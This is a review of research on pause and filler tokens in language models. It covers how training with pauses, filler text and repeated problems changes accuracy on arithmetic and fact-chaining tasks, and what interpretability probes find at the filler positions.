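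Pauses used only in pretraining made a clear difference on just two of the nine tasks. Goyal and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from computation the model does at the pauses when it answers, rather than from better pretraining. But a model with standard pretraining gained little from pauses in finetuning, and nothing from 10 or 50 full stops in the prompt. They guess that standard pretraining strongly biases a model towards quick computation.

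Pause tokens helped a model with 130 million parameters less than they helped a larger one. The smaller model gained on six tasks instead of eight, and it showed no gain on SQuAD. This was unexpected, because a small model has the least capacity to begin with and so seemed likely to benefit most. It may not have enough different computations available to fill the extra positions.

Goyal and colleagues estimate that ten pause tokens after a 100-token prompt require about as much computation as two extra layers. They argue that two layers, which would enlarge the model by about a tenth, couldn't plausibly produce the same gain on SQuAD, but they didn't train such a model to check.

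### Where to put pauses, and how many

When the model was trained with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning, putting them after the question instead of before it helped most on SQuAD, where the score was 55.9 rather than 44.0. On GSM8K the score was 8.5 rather than 8.0, and on one test of physical common sense there was no advantage. Pauses before the question, which could also attend to it in this set-up, still gave better results than no pauses. When pauses were used only in finetuning, the two placements won about equally often.

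The best number of pauses depended on the task. Scores on GSM8K were highest with 10 pauses and fell back to about the ordinary score with 50, while scores on SQuAD were higher with 50 than with 10. Goyal and colleagues suggest that too many pauses overwhelm attention. A model finetuned with 10 pauses still worked well when given anywhere from 5 to 25 before answering. Its performance dropped sharply when it was given none, much as the translation models' performance did without their memory tokens.

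Some words are much harder to predict than others, but a fixed number of pauses treats every word alike. *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) therefore introduces Dynamic Inserting Tokens Training (DIT), which measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the training text and inserts pauses at the least likely words.

Low confidence is an imperfect guide to where pauses help. After "My favourite colour is", a model can't be sure of the next word however long it computes, because many words fit, but after "Mozart's age at death plus 93 is", more computation could resolve the uncertainty. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) point out that DIT can't tell these cases apart, and propose letting the model learn where pauses are worthwhile.

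In their method, one to three pauses follow every token of the text. At each step, the model can name the next word or give a special "don't know" output, which moves the decision to the next pause. Let $t_i$ be the probability of the correct word at step *i*, and $P(i)$ the probability that the model answers at that step. The basic version of the loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sum_i P(i)\,t_i$$

Suppose a word has one pause available, and the correct word's probability is 0.3 before the pause and 0.6 after it. If the model outputs "don't know" with probability 0.8, the sum is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54. Raising the 0.8 to 1 would increase the sum to 0.6, so training pushes the model to wait. If the 0.3 and 0.6 were swapped, training would push it to answer at once. The loss used by Goyal and colleagues counts only the last step and doesn't let the model choose when to answer.

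The software still inserts all the pauses after every token, both in training and when the model runs, so "don't know" determines which output counts but doesn't save any computation. The choices are sensible, though. The output that counts usually comes after few pauses for fragments such as "didn" or words such as "according", where the continuation is nearly certain, and after many pauses for plural nouns such as "students" or "systems".

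Galashov and colleagues finetuned Gemma3-4B, an open Google model, on general web text and compared both kinds of pause training, with three pauses per token:

| Test | No pauses | Pauses, fixed delay | Pauses, model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 24.68 | 24.74 | 27.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49.16 | 52.70 | 54.00 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | 47.60 | 53.16 | 53.91 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, most of the gain comes from having pauses at all. Letting the model decide adds 1.3 and 0.75 points, respectively. On HellaSwag, which offers four possible endings, the first two scores are no better than guessing and the third is only slightly better.

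The advantage is clearer when the models predict ordinary text. In the smaller Gemma1-2B, one pause with the new loss was better than three with the old one. The model with three self-paced pauses also needed only a third of the training data to match ordinary finetuning. A model that used the extra computation on longer passages of real text did worse than a model with a single self-paced pause, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

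Both versions improved a model pretrained without pauses, which Goyal and colleagues had found difficult. Galashov and colleagues suggest their method worked because they put pauses after every token instead of at occasional random places, and gave the first, second and third pause different identities. Pretraining with pauses therefore doesn't seem necessary if finetuning uses them densely enough.

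### Pauses that change what finetuning overwrites

Pauses let a model do more work when it answers, but they also affect training. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to find paths through a graph the models had memorised. The models learned faster with more pauses after the question.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind DIT, argue in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that changes in training explain much of the benefit. They start from the problem that finetuning a model on new material overwrites some of what it knew before. They trained a small transformer on sequences of numbers following one set of arithmetic rules until it was more than 99% accurate. They then trained it on a second set of rules, either normally or with a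 pause after every number and no loss for predicting the pauses.

Both versions learned the second set almost perfectly and forgot a good deal of the first, but the version with pauses forgot much less. Loss on the first set rose to about 1.5 with pauses and about 6 without them, a fourfold gap that held across eight repetitions. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to giving the right number a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 6 to about 0.25%.

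Kim and colleagues' mathematical explanation treats the pause as a change of context. The model learns the new rules in sequences with pauses and still applies the old rules in sequences without them. The more differently the model processes the two kinds of sequence, the less an adjustment for one affects the other. This account doesn't require the model to compute anything useful at the pauses.

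In their second experiment, they examined the token before the pause. They finetuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on synthetic maths problems in which each reasoning step ends with a number and a full stop. Some training texts had a pause after each full stop. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the step's result from the vector at the full stop. The probe was right 28.2% of the time for the model finetuned with pauses, 13.3% for the model finetuned without them, and 18.2% for the model before any finetuning.

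Ordinary finetuning thus removed information from the full stop, while finetuning with pauses added some. Kim and colleagues explain that the model normally uses the full stop's vector to predict the first word of the next step, so the vector becomes specialised for that. When a pause follows the full stop, the model makes this prediction at the pause instead, and the full stop's vector can hold information for later positions. The probe's accuracy was nearly as high, at 27.0%, when the model also had to learn to predict the pauses, so most of this effect comes from where the pauses are.

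Kim and colleagues then finetuned six Qwen and Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on maths. They put pause tokens between reasoning steps and excluded these tokens from the loss. Average maths scores were 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than with ordinary finetuning. On code, three Qwen models gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. General abilities also benefited. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 46.4 on five general tests before finetuning on code, 44.1 after finetuning without pauses and 48.9 after finetuning with them.

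Some of the maths gains depend on very few questions. One of the five tests, AMC23, is so short that each problem is worth 2.5 points. Qwen3-1.7B solved four more AMC23 problems with pauses than without, which accounts for 2.0 points of its 2.5-point average gain across the five tests.

They also compared placements on Qwen3-1.7B, using the same number of pauses each time:

| Finetuning method | Maths average | Code average |
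|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| After the question | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| At random places | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before unlikely words (DIT) | 46.4 | 66.9 |
| Between steps | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Between steps, with loss for predicting pauses | 51.3 | 64.9 |

Only the pauses between steps, trained without a loss for predicting them, clearly helped in both subjects. DIT's poor maths result comes from a competing team's version of the method on one model. The last row also makes the full stop a less likely source of the gains, because training the model to predict the pauses removed the whole benefit here, although it hardly changed what the full stop held in the smaller model.

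The evidence for reduced overwriting is also weaker in real models than in the toy one. Of the maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B could solve before finetuning, it still solved 89.2% after ordinary finetuning and 90.0% after finetuning with pauses. The difference was larger for problems it had previously failed, of which it solved 38.2% after ordinary finetuning and 41.1% after finetuning with pauses. Pauses seem to have helped the model learn to solve new problems at least as much as they helped it retain what it could already do.

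The best evidence that pauses can help through training alone comes from reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. Kim and colleagues had the model write its answers without pauses and inserted pauses only when calculating weight updates. Compared with the usual method, average maths scores rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. Extra computation at the pause positions can't explain the gain, because the model had no pauses while writing those answers. The gains are small, however, and the 4B model got worse on two of the four tests.

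The earlier explanation still applies. Without pauses at answer time, Goyal and colleagues' model trained with pauses in both pretraining and finetuning did much worse, and their model with pauses only in pretraining gained little on most tasks. In Kim and colleagues' method, the pauses act mainly by changing the weights during training.

### Attempts to train the skill into a large model

Some large models benefit from filler without any known training for it. If models need only practice to use filler, training should strengthen this ability in a model that has little of it. Baherwani and colleagues tried such training on Qwen3-235B, which benefits from filler only in a narrow range of settings.

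In their reinforcement learning experiments, the model wrote its own filler before answering either a multiplication of two four-digit numbers or a longer arithmetic problem. It received a reward only for a correct answer. The prompt included ten worked examples with various kinds of filler and a statement that the model could reason "in an encoded manner" through its choice of tokens, so this filler may have carried information.

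On multiplication, the model settled after about 30 training steps on the NATO alphabet ("alpha", "bravo"), colours and fruits as filler. Its choices did not reliably match the filler that improved accuracy. In tests, the NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points before the training but lowered it by 1.7 points afterwards.

Training raised the model's multiplication accuracy without worked examples or filler from 42.0% to 66.5%. But filler barely helped the trained model. On 10,000 problems, it scored 73.62% with random numbers before the answer and 73.19% without them, a difference well within chance. When it wrote its own random numbers, it scored 73.30%.

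Reinforcement learning increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, but barely changed the share it solved in a single attempt. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that filler lets the model explore several candidate answers at once. They have no direct evidence for this, and they note that more varied answers alone would produce the pattern.

They also tried supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example outputs. The examples came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which does benefit from filler, and consisted of dots or counting numbers followed by an answer. Baherwani and colleagues varied the kind of filler and whether the model had to reproduce the filler or only the answer, and they also tried keeping only the problems Opus had solved. In each case, Qwen3-235B became more accurate and learned to produce the filler, but it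 was just as accurate without it.

They attribute this to Opus doing the useful work in its internal vectors, so a row of dots looks the same whether or not the model is using it to compute. Qwen3-235B had only the final answer to learn from, much like Pfau and colleagues' small models when those were trained on dots alone.

The successful methods gave the model far more feedback on its computation at the extra positions. Pfau and colleagues supplied the pair sums, and Galashov and colleagues put pauses before every word of ordinary text, so that predicting each word gave feedback on how the model had used them. This suggests that large models that can use filler without special training learned to do so in pretraining. Even without pauses, the loss at each word also adjusts the computation at the earlier positions used to predict it. A model can therefore learn to prepare results at one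 token for use several tokens later, and Pfau and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models doing this.

The experiments on Qwen3-235B can't establish this, because they cover one model and a short period of training. The multiplication run lasted 114 steps with 1,024 answers each, or about 117,000 answers. By comparison, Pfau and colleagues trained small models on a single task with five passes through 10 million examples, and Goyal and colleagues trained theirs on 200 billion tokens, a tenth of them pauses.

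## Filler tokens in large language models without special training

In 2023, the evidence suggested that language models not trained to use filler gained nothing from it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why models answer more accurately after writing out a chain of thought. One possibility was that the words hardly matter, and the extra tokens give the model room for computation it doesn't write down. If so, a row of dots should also improve accuracy.

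"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The model first wrote 100 chains of thought for each question. It then answered with a row of dots in place of the chain. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest chain, in steps of five. Accuracy did not rise on any benchmark, and on two it fell slightly with long rows of dots, perhaps because the model had seen little text like that in training.

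Most of these benchmarks were a weak test, because written reasoning hardly helped on them either. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the model scored 96% with or without it. AQuA, a set of algebra problems, was a better test because written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Dots provided none of that gain.

In follow-up experiments the same year, models wrote the filler themselves, for example by counting or reciting the alphabet before they answered. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 didn't benefit, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. Puzzlingly, GPT-4 gained about ten percentage points on GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, and did so again with a slightly different prompt, but showed no clear gain on three other maths tasks.

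### Gains in newer models

Two years later, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that many recent models benefit from filler. The prompt contains ten solved problems, an instruction to reply with only a number, the new problem, and a line of filler counting from 1 to, say, 300. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also prefilled the reply, writing its first word, "Answer:", so that the number had to come next. No-CoT accuracy is the share of correct answers under these conditions, and uplift is the number of percentage points that filler adds to it.

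Greenblatt used two sets of problems. The first is computer-generated arithmetic with five to seven nested operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The second has 907 mostly easy competition problems, many from the American middle-school contest MATHCOUNTS and others from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police could handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Greenblatt compiled this second set because the usual benchmarks had leaked into training data. Claude Opus 4.5 could answer 80–90% of the benchmark problems immediately and did no worse on hard ones than on easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

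The table shows no-CoT accuracy in percent, by the number to which the filler counts:

| Model and problems | No filler | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 57.5 | 55.5 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic | 36.8 | 41.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 39.2 | – |
| GPT-4.1, arithmetic | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 14.5 | 11.0 | – |

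On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 gets about four fifths of its largest gain from the first 30 numbers of filler, and the gain shrinks somewhat when the filler is very long. Greenblatt compared results on the same problems with and without filler. For Opus 4.5 on the competition set, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times.

The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy. It got 51% of the competition problems right with counting numbers as filler, 50% with dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum, a dummy Latin text. Changing the sentence that announces the filler, a control discussed in a later section, also made no difference.

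Repeating the problem worked at least as well as adding filler. With five copies of each problem, Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% on the competition set, and with ten copies it scored 59.8% on arithmetic. Weaker models often gained from repeats but not from filler. GPT-5.2 rose from 25.0% to 33.3% on arithmetic with repeats, but only to 26.2% with filler. One likely reason is that each token in a second copy can draw on the whole problem, as a filler token can, but also starts with a vector relevant to the problem.

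The earliest model to benefit was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, whose score on the competition problems rose from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats. Greenblatt has no filler results for this model. The evidence that it benefited is fairly weak, because a gain that size would occur by chance about once in 60 tries and the comparison covered 21 models. The evidence is stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a few months later, whose score rose from 20.9% to 26.1%.

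### Models that gain nothing, and one that got worse

Filler didn't help GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's small Haiku models on either set of problems. Models that do badly without filler tend to gain little from it, but the relationship is loose. Greenblatt thinks that repeating the problem starts to help at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, above which it lets a model handle problems that would take a strong student about 1.3 times as long. The benefit from filler seems to grow more gradually until it matches the benefit from repeating the problem.

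Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit this pattern. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 53.2% to 31.8% when the filler was a count to 100, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 13.6 percentage points with the same filler. Repeating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic accuracy to 68.3%, and filler raised its accuracy on competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%.

Gemini 3 Pro's lower score with counting to 100 as filler may come from how Greenblatt scored the answers. Users can't switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt prefilled the reply and counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) mentions that Gemini models reason much more often with some amounts of filler than with others. If counting to 100 was one of those amounts, the score would drop even if the model's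 arithmetic was no worse.

Greenblatt also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the new prompt. Neither benefited, and their scores changed by 0.3 points or less. This suggests that the finding reversed because the models changed, not because the prompt improved. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both models solved fewer than 17% of the problems, which would make a small benefit hard to detect. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4 had gained ten points on GSM8K in 2023, in a test that used word problems and had GPT-4 write the filler itself.

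### Chains of facts

Maths problems mix many operations, which makes it hard to tell what filler helps with. Greenblatt's 2026 study used questions that link facts the models have already learned. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year found by adding the atomic number of rubidium to 1900. Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is Roger Martin du Gard, who won in 1937. This is a 2-hop question, because the model has to retrieve one fact before it can look up the second. A 3-hop question might then ask for the day of the month on which the winner was born.

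| Model | 2-hop, no filler | 2-hop, filler to 300 | 3-hop, no filler | 3-hop, filler to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%, so guessing doesn't explain most of these results. On 4-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

Each hop depends on the one before, so these gains fit the idea that spreading one step over many positions can free layers for the next. The models may fail on 4-hop questions because they run out of layers, or because errors build up with each hop.

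One question was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is lead, number 82. The question had been the subject of a public bet. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao asked whether language models would soon be able to answer it without writing out any steps. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 20% of the time without filler and 80% of the time with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 got it wrong in all 128 attempts.

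Another caveat is that the Gemini figures may be too high. Greenblatt used the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and sees a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without OpenRouter returning the reasoning. Opus 4 doesn't have this problem, since users can turn its reasoning off, and it gained the same 14 points on 2-hop questions.

### Open models

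Anthropic and Google keep their models' weights private, so outside researchers can't examine what happens at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They tested the models on four kinds of question, with five solved examples in each prompt. For questions like the one about Mozart's age, they kept only facts that the model could usually state when asked directly, so a wrong answer was unlikely to mean that the model didn't know the fact.

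| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | *b* = 50, *c* = 2*b* − 21; what is 2*c* − 29? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

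In the last example *c* is 79 and the answer is 129. The real prompts also define irrelevant variables, so the model has to pick out the right ones. Kimi K2 got an easier version of this task, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

The scores with filler come from amounts picked after the fact because they worked well, which makes filler look somewhat better than it is. This can't explain the result on the equations, where every length of filler gave a significant gain. On sums of two facts, the net gain was small, but many individual answers changed. With counting numbers as filler, DeepSeek V3 corrected 135 of its 1,500 answers and got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without filler.

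Dots, counting numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the Mozart-type questions levelled off about ten points lower. So filler doesn't need to mean anything, but a sequence that is hard for the model to predict may lower its accuracy. Another large open model, Qwen 3 480B, gained about four points from filler on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

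Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a successor to Kimi K2, even though its developers had trained it to reason in writing before answering. With an empty reasoning section prefilled to prevent this reasoning, filler raised the model's accuracy from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations.

### Filler that the model writes

In all these experiments, the prompt contained the filler. A model that writes its own filler is closer to the practical worry, because a user would see only dots and then an answer. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5 examples of filler followed by an answer and told it not to reason in words. On the equations, it scored 28.7% without filler, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25.

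These scores cover only the 927 of 1,300 attempts in which the model followed the format. In about a fifth of the attempts it skipped the dots and answered immediately, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of dots, and in 1% it wrote out its reasoning. If the model broke the format more often on hard problems, the remaining problems would be easier than average and the measured gain somewhat too large.

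Baherwani and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 benefited about as much from filler it wrote itself as from filler in the prompt. The filler was the word "pause", repeated. On products of two four-digit numbers, the model scored 71.8% without filler, 80.7% with filler in the prompt and 82.0% when it wrote the filler itself. On nested arithmetic, the corresponding scores were 45.8%, 52.5% and 53.5%.

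### Thirteen models compared

Baherwani and colleagues also ran the widest comparison. They gave 13 models the same 1,000 problems of each kind, with ten solved examples and filler that counts from 1 to 100. The table shows percent accuracy without and with filler, and whether the researchers could prefill "Answer:".

| Model | Prefilled? | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
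| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
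| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | Yes | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Yes | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Opus 4.6's 30-point gain on arithmetic is the largest in the table and the least trustworthy. Models sometimes write out their reasoning although the prompt forbids it, especially on harder problems. Baherwani and colleagues discard those answers, so the remaining ones may be mostly to easy problems. Prefilling prevents models from reasoning in writing, but the developers of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow it.

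Results for Opus 4.5 show how large this selection effect can be. When the model had to write the counting numbers itself, without a prefilled "Answer:", it reasoned openly in 61% of its arithmetic outputs and got 67.4% of the others right. With the prefill, it almost never reasoned openly and scored 57–58%. Discarding the outputs with open reasoning therefore raised the score by about ten points. Opus 4.6 reasoned openly in about 90% of its outputs when asked to write the numbers, leaving only about 100 of the 1,000 problems to score.

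Among the ten models with a prefilled answer, only the two Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash clearly gained on arithmetic. More of them gained on multiplication, including DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and, by smaller amounts, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. The ability is thus fairly common, but for most models it depends on the task.

### Reasoning traces without content

In all these tests, the model is not allowed to reason in writing. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) started instead with a model that had reasoning switched on. They had noticed that reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions, such as what year someone received an award, even though these questions don't seem to require any reasoning.

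Researchers let Gemini 2.5 Flash write its usual reasoning, replaced that reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. On 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the dummy text. On 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, another test of factual recall, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

The length of the reasoning text affects the model's answers, not just the switch to reasoning mode. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by writing "Let me think." only once in the reasoning section, and the model did consistently worse than with the repeated version. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off and was also wrong after a single "Let me think." It gave the correct year, 2018, after many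 repeats.

The repeated text isn't quite empty in the sense used here, because its length matches that of the reasoning the model had written for the same question, and a long trace might indicate that the question is hard. Gekhman and colleagues also tested fixed lengths, which rule out this cue. On SimpleQA-Verified, the results improved up to 2,048 tokens and then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

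The dummy text never matched real reasoning, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Gekhman and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper what appear to be the scores with ordinary reasoning, 27.9% and 56.9%. If these are comparable, "Let me think." produced more than three quarters of the gain from ordinary reasoning on a single attempt. Their main measure also gives credit when any one of up to 100 attempts is right. They attribute most of the gain on this measure to the content of the reasoning, in which the model recalls related facts that lead it to the answer.

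### Why studies of the same model disagree

Opus 4.5 gives more consistent results across experiments than other models do. On nested arithmetic, counting to 100 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7% in Greenblatt's experiment and from 45.8% to 57.0% in Baherwani and colleagues' version.

With filler, DeepSeek V3's gains in Brauer and colleagues' tests ranged from 3 points on sums of two facts to 30 on equations. In Greenblatt's tests, it went from 16.7% to 18.0% on arithmetic, which could be chance, and from 28.2% to 30.4% on competition problems. The prompts are very similar, since both require an immediate answer, mention the filler and include solved examples, five in one case and ten in the other. The tasks are a more likely cause of the difference, because the gain also varied between tasks within Brauer and colleagues' experiments. Greenblatt's expressions need more operations than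 the equations do, and multiplying two-digit numbers can produce large intermediate results. Extra positions may not help much if the model can't do one of the steps reliably at any position.

The same explanation fits Kimi K2.5, which gained 15 points on Brauer and colleagues' equations but nothing on Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained on multiplication but not on arithmetic. It is a later model than V3, so its results neither confirm nor contradict V3's.

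A model's accuracy without filler is a poor guide, on its own, to whether filler will help. With filler, Kimi K2's accuracy on equations doubled from 18%, while DeepSeek V3's accuracy on Greenblatt's arithmetic problems barely changed from 17%. Baherwani and colleagues do suggest that some minimum ability is necessary, and a model already close to 100% has little left to gain.

The effect of filler on Qwen3-235B depends on the prompt as well as the task. Greenblatt found no significant benefit from counting numbers, and neither did Baherwani and colleagues in their comparison of 13 models. But when Baherwani and colleagues asked the model to count the variables in a piece of code, all 17 kinds of filler helped. On multiplication, random numbers and digits of pi lowered the model's accuracy when the prompt had no solved examples and raised it when there were ten. With 100 tokens of filler,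 the average gain on multiplication across all 17 kinds was 0.9 points with no examples, 1.6 with two, 0.8 with ten and 0.1 with twenty. Whether a researcher concludes that Qwen3-235B can use filler could therefore depend on which combination they try.

The computers that run a model can also affect its score. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% of the multiplication problems right through OpenRouter and 90.6% on Baherwani and colleagues' own machines. That gap is larger than most of the uplifts in the table, so comparing a model with and without filler on the same system is much safer than comparing scores across studies.

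Published filler tests don't yet seem to cover the leading models of late 2026, and the existing problems may be too easy for them. GPT-5.5 already solves nearly all of Baherwani and colleagues' problems without filler. The task length at which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026). The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all of those test tasks too. Testing whether filler still helps such a model would require problems hard enough for it to fail without filler.

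## What models store at filler positions

Accuracy scores can show that filler helps a model, but not how, so Brauer and colleagues examined DeepSeek V3's internal vectors while it answered questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" Tungsten is element 74 and carbon is element 6, so the answer is 80. After the question, the prompt contains "Filler:", then ten dots, then "Answer:".

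*PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, divides such methods into two groups. Observational methods read a model's internal vectors without changing them, which shows what the model represents. Interventional methods change the vectors and measure the effect on the output, which shows what the model uses. Brauer and colleagues used both.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

They first measured how much attention each position gave to each part of the prompt, using 100 questions like the one about Mozart's age. The answer position gives 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and the solved examples, with or without filler.

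Without filler, the answer position's attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40 of 61. With filler, it drops to 3–4% in that layer, while the filler receives 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred. The dots give 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later dots give about a fifth of theirs to earlier dots. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from the question to the filler to the answer, which replaces most of the direct connection.

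Extra tokens can also draw attention away from the question without carrying any information. But if the 13% of attention on the ten dots came evenly from everything else, attention to the question would fall only to about 13.7%. It falls much further, so the dots mainly take attention from the question. Distance could still explain part of the drop, because the dots stand between the question and the answer, and some heads may favour nearby tokens. A head can also give a large weight to a position whose value vector is close to zero, so attention weights show where information could come from, but not what information is passed on.

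### Reading numbers at the dots

To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix, which produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a lower layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the vector at position *t* after layer *l*, "norm" is the rescaling the model does before its last step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result ranks tokens as if the model had to produce its output from that layer. Brauer and colleagues looked only at the numbers in this ranking. For each layer and position, they counted how often the top number was exactly 74, 6 or 80, or the matching value in another question.

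DeepSeek V3 answered 244 of 1,000 such questions correctly with ten dots. For those 244, the table shows where each number was easiest to read:

| Number | In the example | Best position | Best layer | Top number in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | 74 | "Filler:" label | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | 6 | A dot | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | Answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

The first number is readable early in the filler region, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. The first number is most readable at the label in front of the dots, rather than at any of the dots. The label is also an empty token that comes after the question, so the model can use it as it uses the dots.

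The two atomic numbers are easiest to read at different positions but in almost the same layer, as they would be if the model looked them up in parallel. The sum is easiest to read eight layers higher. This fits the rule that a position can use another position's result only in a higher layer, although a number may be present well before the layer where it is easiest to read.

Without filler, the sum is still easy to read at the answer position when the model answers correctly. The two atomic numbers are only weakly readable there, and they don't separate into an earlier and a later position.

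When the model answers wrongly, both atomic numbers are still readable but the sum is missing. At the answer position this is partly true by definition, because the top layers there produce the answer, so the correct sum can't dominate when the answer is wrong. The filler positions are more informative. When Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all of them, the sum was among the two strongest numbers in 21.7% of right answers and 2.0% of wrong ones. Both atomic numbers were in the top two more often in wrong answers (55.4%) than in right ones (34.0%), because in wrong answers the sum rarely took one of the top two places. Kimi K2 showed the same pattern.

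Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves both facts and fails to add them. But their measure counts only the correct sum, so it can't distinguish a model that never added the numbers from one that added them and got 79. On another task, where the question was about the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was readable in 58.3% of DeepSeek V3's right answers but only 47.9% of its wrong ones, which suggests that the model sometimes failed to retrieve the name.

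*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that vectors use the same coordinates in every layer. That paper's alternative, the Jacobian lens, corrects for changes between layers by estimating how a small change to a vector would affect the model's present and later outputs, averaged over many texts. Brauer and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3. For all three numbers, it gave the same best layer and position as the logit lens, with success rates within two percentage points.

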